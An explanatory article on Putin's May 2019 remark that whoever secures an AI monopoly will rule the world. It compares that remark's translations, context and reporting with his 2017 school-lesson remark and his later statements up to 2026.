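# Putin's May 2019 remark that an AI monopoly would make its holder "ruler of the world"

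## What Putin said on 30 May 2019, in Russian and in English

On 30 May 2019 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told a meeting in Moscow that if someone could have a monopoly in artificial intelligence (AI), everyone there knew what would follow: "they will rule the world." TASS, the Russian state news agency, published the remark in English the same afternoon in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. By then many governments had national plans for AI, and Russia was writing one. The remark is easy to confuse with a better-known one from 1 September 2017, when Putin told school pupils that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world.

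### The meeting at School 21

Putin was speaking at School 21, a training centre for software engineers founded by the Russian state and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which the state controls. *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019), a report by the American defence news site Defense One, gives both the venue and its founders. Someone who half remembers that Putin once talked to schoolchildren about AI may well take School 21 for the place, but that talk was in 2017.

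News agencies did not agree on what to call the event. Interfax's *Russia should set up special regimes for AI investment* calls it a conference. Three days later, TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019) calls it a "government meeting". That label is best avoided because "the government" in Russia normally means the cabinet, which Dmitry Medvedev headed as prime minister in 2019, and nothing in the reporting points to a cabinet session. The event was a meeting on one subject, held at a training centre, with the president as the main speaker, so "a meeting on the development of AI" is an accurate description.

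The news reports name few of the people in the room. Maksim Akimov, a deputy prime minister, spoke about the budget. Defense One mentions "ministers" without naming them. TASS illustrated its story with a photograph of Putin beside German Gref, the chief executive of Sberbank, so Gref probably attended, although the caption does not give the occasion.

Russia was then writing its national AI strategy, and Gref's bank, Sberbank, had a large part in the work. In January 2019 Putin told the government to submit proposals for the strategy by 25 February, with Sberbank's participation (Samuel Bendett 2019, *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*). On 27 February he set a deadline of 15 June for the strategy itself (Bendett 2019, *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*). That date slipped, and Sberbank's draft went to Putin for review during the summer (Bendett 2019, *Sneak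 Preview*). He approved the final text on 10 October by decree No. 490.

### What the line was doing in the speech

Reporters rearranged this speech. TASS puts the monopoly line near the top of its story and the call for Russian self-reliance near the end, while Defense One does the reverse. Both put the monopoly line directly after a sentence about fast decisions, which is the most important connection. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Defense One took its account from TASS, but the connection is still fairly safe. The other steps below are in the order that fits the logic of the argument, which may not be the order in which Putin spoke.

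Putin began by saying that AI analyses huge amounts of information and supports quick decisions in real time, which gives whoever uses it a great advantage in quality and effectiveness. TASS summed up the benefit as quicker decisions and more efficient administration, and the areas Putin went on to list were the economy, labour productivity, education, health care and daily life. His reasoning was that an organisation that decides faster and on better information beats one that does not, although readers today may take the "ruler of the world" line to refer to a machine more intelligent than any human being.

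The monopoly line takes that advantage to its limit. If several states or companies have AI, their gains partly cancel out, but if only one has it, nobody can match its decisions. Better decisions do not by themselves give the holder power over other people, however. An army, a bank and a health service may all work better with AI without their owner ruling anyone abroad. To show that the advantage leads to world rule, Putin would have had to explain how the holder turns efficiency into command, whether through weapons, markets or other countries' dependence on its technology, and why the others could not copy the technology or combine against its owner. He explained neither, at least in the reported passages, and said that the consequences were clear to everyone. The sentence is therefore thin as an argument, though it was enough to tell a room of officials that the stakes were high.

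Putin then said that the struggle for technological leadership, above all in AI, had "already become a field of global competition", and that new products and solutions were appearing at an exponentially growing speed. Many countries had adopted AI strategies, but Russia had yet to adopt one, with a deadline two weeks away.

He then demanded "technological sovereignty" in AI, which he called the most important condition for the viability of Russian business and the economy, for citizens' quality of life, and for the security and defence capability of the state. Defence came last in that list, and he did not mention weapons or war in the monopoly sentence. The President of the Russian Federation's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the October decree with the strategy attached, later defined the term as the "necessary level" of Russian self-sufficiency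 in AI, to be reached partly by using mostly domestic technology. That is much less than cutting the country off from foreign suppliers, and less still than controlling what everyone else may use.

He also wanted "universal solutions" and not only algorithms for highly specialised tasks. He described these as solutions that would have the greatest effect in any industry, which suggests he meant technology with wide practical use rather than artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the whole range of problems a person can. The October strategy does discuss general intelligence, as a hard scientific problem whose solution might have bad consequences as well as good ones. But most of the document is about uses such as predicting equipment failures, planning supplies and analysing medical images.

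So the monopolist in the speech is most naturally read as someone other than Russia, since Putin was giving a reason why Russia must not depend on a foreign holder of the technology. But in the reported speech he neither disclaimed a monopoly for Russia nor said that one would be wrong in anybody's hands. Defense One took the line as a restatement of his belief that AI would give unprecedented power, including military power, to any government with a big enough lead. His stated goal was more modest than the image of a world ruler. He said Russia should become one of the key platforms for solving complex scientific problems, with scientists from around the world taking part. Interfax reported that he wanted "leading positions" in AI, in the plural.

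Three days later, Gref was blunter in a state television interview reported by TASS. He declined to promise Russia first place, calling that task unsolvable for now, but thought a place in the top five was realistic. His reason was that Russia had its own search engine and social networks, which few countries had.

The strategy that Putin approved in October contains the same fear of being shut out, put in commercial terms. Paragraph 16 describes a few leading participants in the global AI market as working to secure their dominance and putting up barriers against everyone else. The next paragraph sets Russia the aim of joining the group of world leaders, and an earlier one envisages Russian technology gaining a significant share of the world market. The strategy describes dominance by a few participants rather than a monopoly, and it doesn't mention anyone ruling the world, but it is a better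 source on Russian policy than Putin's rhetoric is.

### The money and the other requests

Much of the meeting was about funding. Putin wanted a large increase in funding for AI research, along with incentives for private investment and corporate laboratories, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). Akimov said a federal AI project might receive around 90 billion rubles ($1.3 billion by TASS's conversion) over six years, but only if it was approved. The money would support research on algorithms and mathematical methods, help leading companies build prototypes, and subsidise first trials of the technology. Akimov thought the state should share the risk of these trials with private firms. He expected the project to be ready by October, but the October decree gave the government until 15 December to draw it up and approve it.

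Defense One put the possible investment, which was a proposal rather than a budget, at up to $1.4 billion over the next several years. This figure and the one from TASS are almost certainly conversions of the same 90 billion rubles. At the end of May 2019 a dollar cost about 65 rubles, which makes the sum roughly $1.38 billion, so TASS seems to have rounded down and Defense One up. Giving the figure in rubles avoids the discrepancy.

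Spread evenly, the sum would have come to 15 billion rubles a year, or about $230 million. The October strategy estimated worldwide investment in AI technologies at about $40 billion, after it had tripled between 2014 and 2017. By that measure, Russia's officials were discussing what it would cost to stay in the competition, and nobody at the meeting proposed spending enough that it could have secured a monopoly.

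Besides money, Putin called for digital education for the public and retraining in certain professions, because he thought AI could not spread unless society was ready for it. He wanted flexible legislation, special terms for private investors, patent protection inside Russia, and safeguards for citizens' rights and safety. He urged companies to join in and offered to talk personally to any that hesitated. He expected some of the basic research, including work on AI modelled on the human brain, to take place at international mathematical centres due to open in Moscow, St Petersburg and Sochi in 2020.

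He also listed strong teaching in mathematics and physics, cheap and widespread internet access, and a Moscow State University team that had just won the world programming championship as Russia's advantages. The monopoly remark is a single sentence in the middle of this programme. Readers who see only that sentence get a fair idea of how much Putin thought was at stake, but learn almost nothing about what he spent the meeting asking for.

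### The wording

TASS and Defense One both give the line in English only. Their versions match closely.

| Part of the sentence | TASS | Defense One |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "If someone can have a monopoly" | "If someone can provide a monopoly" |
| The field | "in the field of artificial intelligence" | the same words |
| The aside | "then the consequences are clear to all of us" | the same words |
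| The outcome | "they will rule the world" | "he will rule the world" |

Two English versions of one Russian sentence do not fix the Russian, but the places where they differ give some idea of it.

Both translators wrote the "if" sentence with "can" and "will", not "could" and "would", so Putin treated a monopoly in AI as something that might happen. He did not say that it was likely, that anyone was close to it, or when it might come about. A paraphrase such as "Putin predicts that AI will produce a ruler of the world" turns his conditional statement into a forecast.

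The translations differ in the verb. Defense One uses "provide a monopoly", which is odd English and suggests that the translator chose the wrong meaning of обеспечить (obespechit), which can mean to provide, secure or ensure. If so, "provide" is closer to the dictionary, but "secure" better conveys the sense. TASS's "have" reads more smoothly but loses some of the meaning, because a person can have a monopoly by luck or inheritance, whereas securing one takes effort and suggests keeping rivals out afterwards.

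The 2019 remark is conditional on a monopoly, meaning sole control of the technology by one holder, which is much more than being ahead. If two or three competitors have comparable systems, no one has a monopoly and the remark does not apply. The 2017 remark required only leadership. Writers who put "leads in AI" or "masters AI" into the 2019 remark change its meaning, even though the ending stays the same.

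In the aside about consequences, "all of us" includes both Putin and his listeners, and it presents world rule as something they already accept. Those words turn what would be a flat pronouncement into an appeal to common knowledge, which is much more typical of a chairman trying to move a meeting along to its business.

Putin names no country in either version. "Someone" could be a state, a company or a person, though the context (global competition, other countries' strategies) makes a state or a large company the most likely reading. The pronoun at the end doesn't help identify who is meant. Russian grammar treats кто-то ("someone") as masculine singular whatever it refers to, so the "he" in Defense One does not mean a man. TASS's "they" is the English singular "they" and does not mean a group. Even so, "he" may wrongly suggest an individual autocrat, perhaps Putin himself, and "they"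 may wrongly suggest foreigners.

The last phrase made the line quotable. English writers usually connect it with властелин мира (vlastelin mira), "ruler of the world" or "master of the world", the phrase from the 2017 remark. The 2019 sentence very probably contains it too, but the English alone cannot prove this, because "will rule the world" could equally well translate a plain Russian verb.

The Russian and English differ in tone. Властелин, from the same root as власть ("power"), is a literary, old-fashioned word for a lord or master. The neutral term for someone who governs a country is правитель (pravitel). Russian readers know властелин from *Властелин колец*, the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. In a meeting about patents and training courses, the word sounds slightly like something from a storybook, and a listener could take it as half a joke or as deliberate grandeur.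 "Rule the world" keeps the scale of the claim but weakens the literary tone. "Master of the world" keeps more of both. The phrase doesn't specify a mechanism in either language, such as conquest, economic control or a world government, so a writer who attaches one to it is interpreting.

Assuming the two Russian expressions discussed above, a close English rendering would be that if someone manages to secure a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence, the consequences are clear to us all: he will be master of the world. This is a gloss and should not appear in quotation marks as Putin's words. The Russian should be copied from the Kremlin's transcript of the meeting, not translated back from the English. A direct quotation in English should cite TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019), time-stamped 14:50 on 30 May, and keep "have" and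 "they" as TASS printed them.

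## The 2017 remark and Putin's later statements

Putin made the better-known remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised "open lesson" for schools across the country, which he held in the Yaroslavl Region, north-east of Moscow. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives the expected online audience as more than a million pupils. The lesson in effect advertised Russian technology, with videos about new nuclear icebreakers, the Northern Sea Route, a launch centre for very heavy rockets, and telemedicine.

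Putin told the pupils that AI was the future of all mankind, not only of Russia, and that it brought huge opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee. The translation on GantNews, a local American news site that apparently took it from CNN, reads: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." It would be better, Putin added, if no particular "pair of hands" got a monopoly. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it already did with nuclear technology. Without the comments about monopoly and sharing, the remark sounds like an ambition or a threat, but in full it is a statement of how much is at stake, followed by a reassurance.

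Sharing AI on the nuclear model would be less generous than it sounds. Russia builds nuclear power stations in other countries for payment or on credit, and often supplies the fuel afterwards. The customers get electricity, while Russia keeps its lead and gains some influence over them. A country that led in AI could likewise sell access to it and remain the leader. Putin's promise therefore addresses the fear that Russia would keep AI to itself, but other countries could still end up depending on foreign technology, which was his own complaint in 2019.

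### The English translations of 2017

The English versions agree on the main sentence, with a small difference in wording. The Associated Press's *Putin* (2017), published the day he spoke, has "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere" where CNN and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, have "whoever". But the Associated Press story opens by paraphrasing him as saying that whoever reaches "a breakthrough" in AI will come to dominate the world. This changes the condition from leading the field to making a single advance, and a laboratory that makes a breakthrough may lose its advantage within months. The direct quotation is therefore better to quote than the opening paraphrase.

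The translations differ more on monopoly. In the Associated Press version, Putin said it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", which is a firm judgement. In CNN's version he wanted to prevent a monopoly, which suggests a policy. RT reported only that he would not like to see one. In all three he disapproves of a monopoly, whoever holds it, which is enough for the comparison with 2019. The Associated Press also shortened his promise to share, omitting the comparison with nuclear technology and the condition that Russia must first become the leader, so he seems to be making other nations an immediate offer.

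The Associated Press story ends with Putin's prediction that drones will fight future wars, and that a side will have to surrender once all its drones are destroyed. Nothing in the story shows that he meant this as an explanation of how the leader in AI would come to rule the world.

Fox News's copy of the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017) could also cause minor confusion about when Putin spoke. It is dated 19 September, a Tuesday, but the text still gives the day of his remarks as "Friday".

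### Leadership and monopoly

| | 1 September 2017 | 30 May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | School pupils across Russia | Officials at a meeting in Moscow |
| Purpose | To interest young people in technology | To get a national strategy written and funded |
| Condition for ruling the world | Becoming the leader in AI | Having a monopoly in AI |
| Attitude to a monopoly | Undesirable, whoever holds it | No judgement in the reported words |
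| Promise to share | Yes, if Russia leads | Absent from the news reports |

The last row is the least certain because reporters quoted only a small part of the 2019 speech. The closest their accounts come to a promise to give technology away is Putin's wish for scientists from around the world to work on problems in Russia. Such a promise would have been out of place anyway, because the meeting was about how to pay for the technology.

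The most important difference is that the 2017 remark was about whoever leads in AI, while the 2019 remark was about someone with a monopoly. A monopolist is always the leader, so if the 2017 remark is true, the 2019 one must be too. The 2019 remark is the weaker claim because it does not cover a leader without a monopoly.

If one country had the best AI, a second was slightly behind, and neither could give orders to the other, that would refute the 2017 remark. It would not refute the 2019 remark, because neither country would have a monopoly. The example is realistic, since Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly so Russia must up its game* (2023) describes China and the United States as leading the development of AI, and neither of them ruled the world.

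The 2019 remark also combines two consecutive sentences from 2017. Its conclusion, about the ruler of the world, comes from the first, and its condition, about a monopoly, comes from the second. It omits Putin's 2017 opinion that a monopoly would be a bad thing.

Putin may not have noticed that he had changed "leader" to "monopoly". Perhaps he was repeating a favourite line from memory. The evidence for this view is fairly good. In 2017 he went straight from discussing the leader to discussing a monopolist, as if the one would naturally become the other. In 2019 he spoke of a struggle for technological leadership in the same speech as the monopoly line. When he recalled the phrase in November 2026, he seems to have gone back to leadership, and he said he had used it ten years earlier, though it was nine.

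"Monopoly" suits Putin's 2019 argument better than "leadership" would, because he wanted Russia to have its own AI technology. If a foreign supplier were only ahead of its competitors, Russia could buy from it, or from the runner-up if it refused to sell. A monopolist could charge whatever it wanted or refuse to sell at all, which would give Russia a much stronger reason to have its own technology. Putin used the word for the same purpose again in 2023.

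The word was probably apt but not deliberately chosen. The change is not good evidence that Putin considered AI less powerful in 2019 than in 2017.

### From world rule to dependence, 2023 to 2025

Putin raised the subject of monopoly again on 24 November 2023 at AI Journey, the annual AI conference in Moscow. Reuters reported that he warned against a Western monopoly in AI and said a much more ambitious Russian strategy was on its way. The monopoly he called unacceptable was a foreign one inside Russia. This is a much narrower idea than in 2019, when he spoke of the whole field of AI. A foreign company can dominate the Russian market while facing plenty of competition elsewhere, if Russia has nothing good enough of its own.

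He was also more specific about the harm. Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023), an independent Russian news site's retelling of the speech, reports that he called the dominant Western systems "xenophobic" and accused them of the "cancellation" of Russian culture. He wanted models rooted in Russia's traditional culture instead. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it suggests how the holder of AI could gain power over others, which the 2019 remark did not explain. If people in many countries put their questions to the same few systems, the companies that build those systems have some influence over what those people believe.

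On 19 November 2025, at the same conference, Putin made this argument openly about language models, the systems behind chatbots. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* quotes him as saying that such models can influence people's worldviews and shape "the semantic space of entire countries". He said Russia therefore could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", and that owning the technology was a matter of national sovereignty. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he proposed a national body to coordinate work on Russian models.

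Russia could depend critically on foreign AI even without a monopoly. It could have five competing suppliers and still be dependent if all five were in countries that might cut it off, or if switching between them took years. Putin in fact described the field as competitive. He said in TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* that not only the largest companies but "entire leading countries" were competing for language models of their own. By 2025, then, his concern had shifted from one holder having all the AI to Russia having too little.

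### The speech of 26 November 2026

A year later Putin took up the old phrase himself, again at AI Journey, which he attends every year according to the newspaper Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). Two of the headlines that followed contradict each other. The Russian site Infox.ru published *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026), which means "The country that leads in AI will become master of the world", with the last Russian word misspelt. The next day the Turkish news site Haberler published *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026), which reported Putin as saying that possessing AI does not guarantee ruling the world.

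*Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ), gives the fullest account of the passage. Putin recalled saying ten years earlier that a country which achieved leadership in creating AI would be "ruler of the world" (властелин мира), then said that the situation had changed radically since. He said that possessing even the newest generation of AI no longer guarantees either technological superiority or stable long-term development ("уже не гарантирует ни технологическое превосходство, ни устойчивое долгосрочное развитие"). To hold leading positions, he said, a country must also get people and autonomous systems to work together well, and reorganise its management, production, economy and social services for that purpose.

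The outlets reported different parts of this passage. *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business news company RBC (РБК), focuses on Putin's change of mind. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All Areas* (2026), from the state's foreign-language service Sputnik, leaves out the phrase "ruler of the world".

| Outlet | "Master of the world" | What AI does not guarantee |
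|---|---|---|
| Infox.ru | A present warning, first made 10 years ago | Not mentioned |
| Prime | A past claim, now out of date | Technological superiority or long-term development |
| RBC | A past claim, now revised | Superiority |
| Sputnik | Not mentioned | Technological superiority |
| Haberler | Denied | Ruling the world |

Infox most likely reported the first half of Putin's thought and missed the second. Its story went up at 18:43 Moscow time, four minutes before Prime's, and the misspelt headline suggests haste. A reporter who heard Putin recall that the leading country would be master of the world, but filed before he said that things had changed, would write roughly what Infox wrote. The story is also imprecise in making several leading countries masters of the world, since only one country could be.

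Putin may have mentioned the phrase twice at the event, once with approval. Infox.ru quotes him as saying "I spoke about this as long as 10 years ago", which sounds more like a claim of foresight than a correction. Only the Kremlin's transcript can rule out a second, approving mention. The evidence for the reversal is still fairly strong, because Prime quotes the main sentence directly and RBC, which is privately owned, summarises it in the same way. Sputnik's agreement adds little, since it belongs to the same state media group as Prime.

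Haberler's headline seems to combine "ruling the world", from the claim that Putin recalled, with "does not guarantee", from the next sentence. The summary is reasonable, because a country whose AI does not even make it technologically superior is unlikely to rule the world with it. But in the words that Prime quotes, Putin denied a guarantee of technological superiority, so Haberler's wording would be inaccurate as a direct quotation.

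The Russian reports also differ on which of his earlier remarks Putin was revising. Prime gives the condition as leadership, as in 2017, while RBC's headline gives it as monopoly, as in 2019. "Ten years ago" fits 2017 better, since it is off by one year for that remark and by two and a half for the 2019 one. The keywords attached to RBC's article also include "leadership" but not "monopoly". Putin was therefore probably recalling his words to the school pupils, with RBC's headline writer substituting the condition from 2019. However, RBC attaches the quoted phrase «властелин мира» to a monopoly, which slightly supports the view that Putin used the phrase in 2019 too.

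Strictly speaking, Putin did not contradict the 2019 line. Possessing the newest AI is a weaker condition than leading the field, because several countries may possess it at once, and it is much weaker than having a monopoly. He could consistently hold that possession alone guarantees nothing and that a monopoly would still make its holder master of the world. He did withdraw the claim about leadership when he said that the situation had changed. His words "no longer" imply that the old claim was right when he made it. Sputnik's English has only "does not guarantee", which loses that implication.

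He was still worried about foreign control. According to Sputnik, he said in the same speech that Russia must avoid a situation where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of people. He thought AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, but he opposed excessive prohibitions because he thought blocking the technology could not work.

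### A monopoly that nobody can keep

Five days later, on 1 December 2026, Putin came closer to the subject of his 2019 remark. He told an investment forum run by VTB, a Russian state bank, that even large corporations that invest heavily in AI can hardly keep the results to themselves. "Corporations spend the money, and then it spreads all over the world," he said, according to the Life.ru report *Путин* (2026). He put global AI investment at $2.75 trillion for 2026 and expected more than $4 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is many times the $40 billion in Russia's 2019 strategy, though the two may not count the same things.

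This bears on the 2019 remark more directly than the conference speech does, because it concerns whether anyone can secure a monopoly in AI. In 2019 Putin treated such a monopoly as something somebody might secure, but in 2026 he thought a company could hardly hold on to one. The 2019 remark can still be true, but it matters less if nobody can secure a monopoly. However, his 2026 comment was about corporations, and a government can keep a technology to itself in ways a company can't, such as restricting exports or classifying research.

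## How the line was reported and what it can be cited for

The 2019 line received little attention in English-language news. None of these four reports from the time of the meeting mentioned ruling the world in its headline.

| Report | What the headline led on | Where the line stood |
|---|---|---|
| TASS, 14:50 on 30 May | Quick decisions | Second paragraph |
| TASS, 16:10 on 30 May | Funding for research | Absent |
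| Interfax, 30 May | Special rules for investment | Absent |
| Defense One | The coming national strategy | Third paragraph from the end |

TASS came closest to treating the monopoly line as news. The summary under its first headline described AI as determining "the future of the whole world", so its editors did not mind grand language, but they left the monopoly line out of their second story eighty minutes later. Defense One found Putin's interest in protecting intellectual property and citizens' rights surprising, but it introduced the monopoly line as a belief he was repeating. That repetition is probably why nobody treated the line as news.

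Specialists seem to have taken the same view. *For Your AIs Only*, a 2019 podcast episode from CNA, an American defence research organisation, featured Samuel Bendett and covered the 30 May meeting. The episode notes mention the national priorities, the slipping date of the strategy and Russia's new AI centres, but not the line. The notes are short, so they are only weak evidence of what the speakers discussed.

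Russian-language outlets may have given the line more prominence. When RBC reported Putin's change of mind in November 2026, its headline gave monopoly as the condition for ruling the world, which suggests that the 2019 wording was still circulating in Russian.

### The headlines of September 2017

The 2017 remark was received very differently. RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* set the pattern. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, drawing on the Associated Press, used almost the same headline, as did India's Firstpost with *Country to lead the development of Artificial Intelligence will dominate the world*. Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence* was one of the few to lead on something else, and it is the only one of these headlines to mention monopoly.

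Putin's remark drew attention partly because newspapers were already following an argument about the dangers of AI. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* points out that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had quarrelled in public over the subject only weeks before, with Zuckerberg calling talk of doomsday "irresponsible". Musk soon replied to Putin's remark, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3." Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017) printed the remark and the reply together on 4 September.

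Musk did not dispute Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world, though people often read his comment as a rebuttal. He was describing the harm that the race to lead might do to everyone. A third world war could break out before anyone had won, for example because one state feared that another was about to win. Musk also specified competition between nations, while Putin's sentence had not said who would compete.

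The exchange drew attention away from the rest of Putin's answer. According to Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, his reassurances about monopoly and sharing were "lost in the din".

### Which remark people quote

Most writers who quote Putin on AI still use the 2017 remark. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, opens with it and credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. It came out a year before the 2019 remark, so it is evidence only of how quickly the 2017 remark became a standard opening.

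Later works are a better test because both remarks were available to quote by then. *The Outsider*, Nocetti's 2020 study of Russian AI for the French think tank Ifri, discusses the strategy that came out of the 2019 meeting at some length but opens with the 2017 remark, which Nocetti calls hyperbole. The technology news site TechRadar made the 2017 remark its quote of the day in July 2026, seven years after the 2019 one (TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*).

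The remark also appears in writing on AI safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes it in a passage on people who might deliberately build power-seeking AI, just after a speculation by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that someone like Putin might do so. The survey cites the remark only to show that Putin acknowledged the power of AI, and the remark supports that claim. But a reader could easily take it for a statement of intent because it follows Hinton's speculation.

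An undated "Putin said that whoever has AI will rule the world" probably refers to his 2017 remark, unless the text mentions a monopoly or the Moscow meeting.

### Errors to check for

**Dates and places.** Axios dates the 2017 lesson to 2 September, a day late. AIwire, a trade news site retelling the Associated Press story, wrongly places it in Moscow, which makes it easier to confuse with the 2019 meeting. In November 2026 Putin dated his own remark to ten years earlier, which would wrongly place it in 2016. The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) is dated October 2025, but it places the 2017 remark six years earlier, so it probably describes Russia in 2023.

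Defense One replaced "monopoly" with "a big enough lead" in the sentence introducing the 2019 quotation. RBC's 2026 headline apparently did the opposite and replaced leadership with monopoly. Other writers use "control", as AIwire did in its 2017 headline, which blurs the distinction between leading in AI and having a monopoly on it.

The swap would hardly matter under one theory. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, connected Putin's comments with a fear held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Musk that one AI project might reach superintelligence so fast that it would leave every competing project far behind. The leader would then become a monopolist almost at once. But Putin did not make this argument in the reported parts of either speech, so a writer who relies on it should credit it to Bostrom.

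Putin said "whoever" in the 2017 remark, but The Verge's *Putin says the nation that leads in AI 'will be the ruler'* changed this to a nation, and Firstpost and Fox Business changed it to a country. AIwire read him more carefully, taking the leader to be a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. "Nation" or "country" is probably close to what he meant, because he spoke of a country when he recalled the phrase in 2026. Neither word should be added to a quotation, though, especially of the 2019 line, where "someone" could mean a company with a monopoly.

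**Some outlets reported the warning as a plan.** Meyer noted that "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world, and corrected them by quoting his objection to a monopoly. Some of the distortion was in the tone. WIRED opened its story, which CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reproduces, with a joke about Russian pupils getting "tips on planetary domination" from their president.

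Meyer's correction does not apply to the 2019 remark because it depends on sentences from the school lesson. A writer who wants to show that the 2019 line was a warning has to cite the passage on technological sovereignty. Calling a remark a warning also does not imply that the speaker had good intentions. *Inside the Russian digital domain*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, accepts that Putin spoke against a monopoly in 2017 but dismisses his promise to share as not credible.

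Defense One gave the 2019 line a military meaning by mentioning military power when introducing it, although Putin mentioned defence separately, as one of several reasons for technological sovereignty. TechRadar similarly placed the 2017 remark "in the context of national security", although Putin was talking to schoolchildren.

The military interpretation has some basis, since Nocetti found that the defence sector dominated both basic AI research and its application in Russia. Nocetti's study is therefore a good source on the military side of Russian AI, but the 2019 line is a poor one.

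### Ambition, warning or request for money

The line can be read as a statement of ambition, a warning about someone else's monopoly, or an argument for domestic spending.

The remark can be read as ambition, partly because Putin sounded confident about Russia. He told the meeting that the country had "good starting conditions and serious competitive advantages", and according to Defense One, he named computer vision, voice recognition and cybersecurity as fields where it already had world-class products. He also wanted leading positions for Russia, and he did not repeat his 2017 objection to monopolies, at least in the reported passages. A president who thinks AI brings world power and wants his country near the top may well want that power for himself.

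Events in Russia that summer partly fit this picture. Gaaze (2019), in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, described a planned platform on which Sberbank and the city of Moscow would experiment with anonymised data on payments, parking tickets and health screenings. The council overseeing it would include two Kremlin representatives but only one cabinet member. Gaaze argued that the Kremlin meant to control Russian AI development and use AI to win elections, whereas the United States and China had spread responsibility so widely that neither the military nor business nor the political leadership could monopolise the field.

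This is the best evidence that the Russian state wanted any kind of AI monopoly. But it is an opinion article that does not mention the 2019 line, and it describes power over Russian voters and bank customers. The evidence that Russia wanted a monopoly abroad is much weaker, since Putin and Gref both set far more modest goals for the country.

More of the speech supports reading the line as a warning. Putin went on to demand technological sovereignty, and a country that expected to hold the monopoly itself would not need to worry about its supply of the technology. His objections to monopoly in 2017 and 2023 also support this reading. In 2023 he called foreign dominance of AI in Russia "dangerous and inadmissible", according to AP, but that is only indirect evidence for 2019 because he said it after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when relations with the West were far worse. The reading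 is also weakened by the fact that Putin named no foreign power in 2019.

The occasion supports reading the remark as an argument for spending. Putin was speaking to the people who would have to find the money, and Bendett had reported in March that he had given the government until 1 July to find ways to stimulate investment. Akimov assured the meeting that work on the rest of the national digital economy programme would not stop, because AI would get an additional project of its own. He probably said so because somebody was worried about losing funds to AI. A warning that whoever monopolises AI would rule the world is useful to a president who wants ministries and companies to pay for something new.

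The last two readings are compatible. The sentence is a warning, and Putin used it at that meeting because of the need for money. Someone quoting the line can safely write that he invoked the danger of an AI monopoly while urging Russia to fund and develop its own technology. Writing that he declared his aim of ruling the world through AI would go well beyond the evidence.

### What the line cannot prove

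The line is good evidence of how Putin described the stakes of AI to Russian officials in 2019, but not that an AI monopoly would make anyone ruler of the world, because he gave no reasons that a reader could check.

The remark is also not evidence of how good Russia was at AI, though writers often use it to introduce Russia as a leading competitor. Specialists were sceptical at the time. Less than four months after the meeting, the journal of RUSI, a British defence think tank, published *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?* (Dear, 2019), which compared the rhetoric with social and economic indicators. Dear concluded that neither Russia's small commercial software industry nor its state-controlled research sector was likely to support the Kremlin's hopes.

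*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a CNA study for the US Department of Defense, found that Russia was improving but still behind the larger players. Russia was short of technical experts, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. It also relied heavily on federal funding and state-owned companies, and some Russians worried that this discouraged initiative and risk-taking. The public money that Putin called for in 2019 was therefore not a simple solution.

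Russia's position in AI had not improved by about 2025, judging by *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*, a brief from the American technology and security site OODA Loop. The brief contrasts the 2017 remark with Russia's absence three years into the boom, despite the country's engineering talent, its search engine Yandex and its social network VKontakte. In 2019, Gref had based his hopes for Russia on similar home-grown companies.
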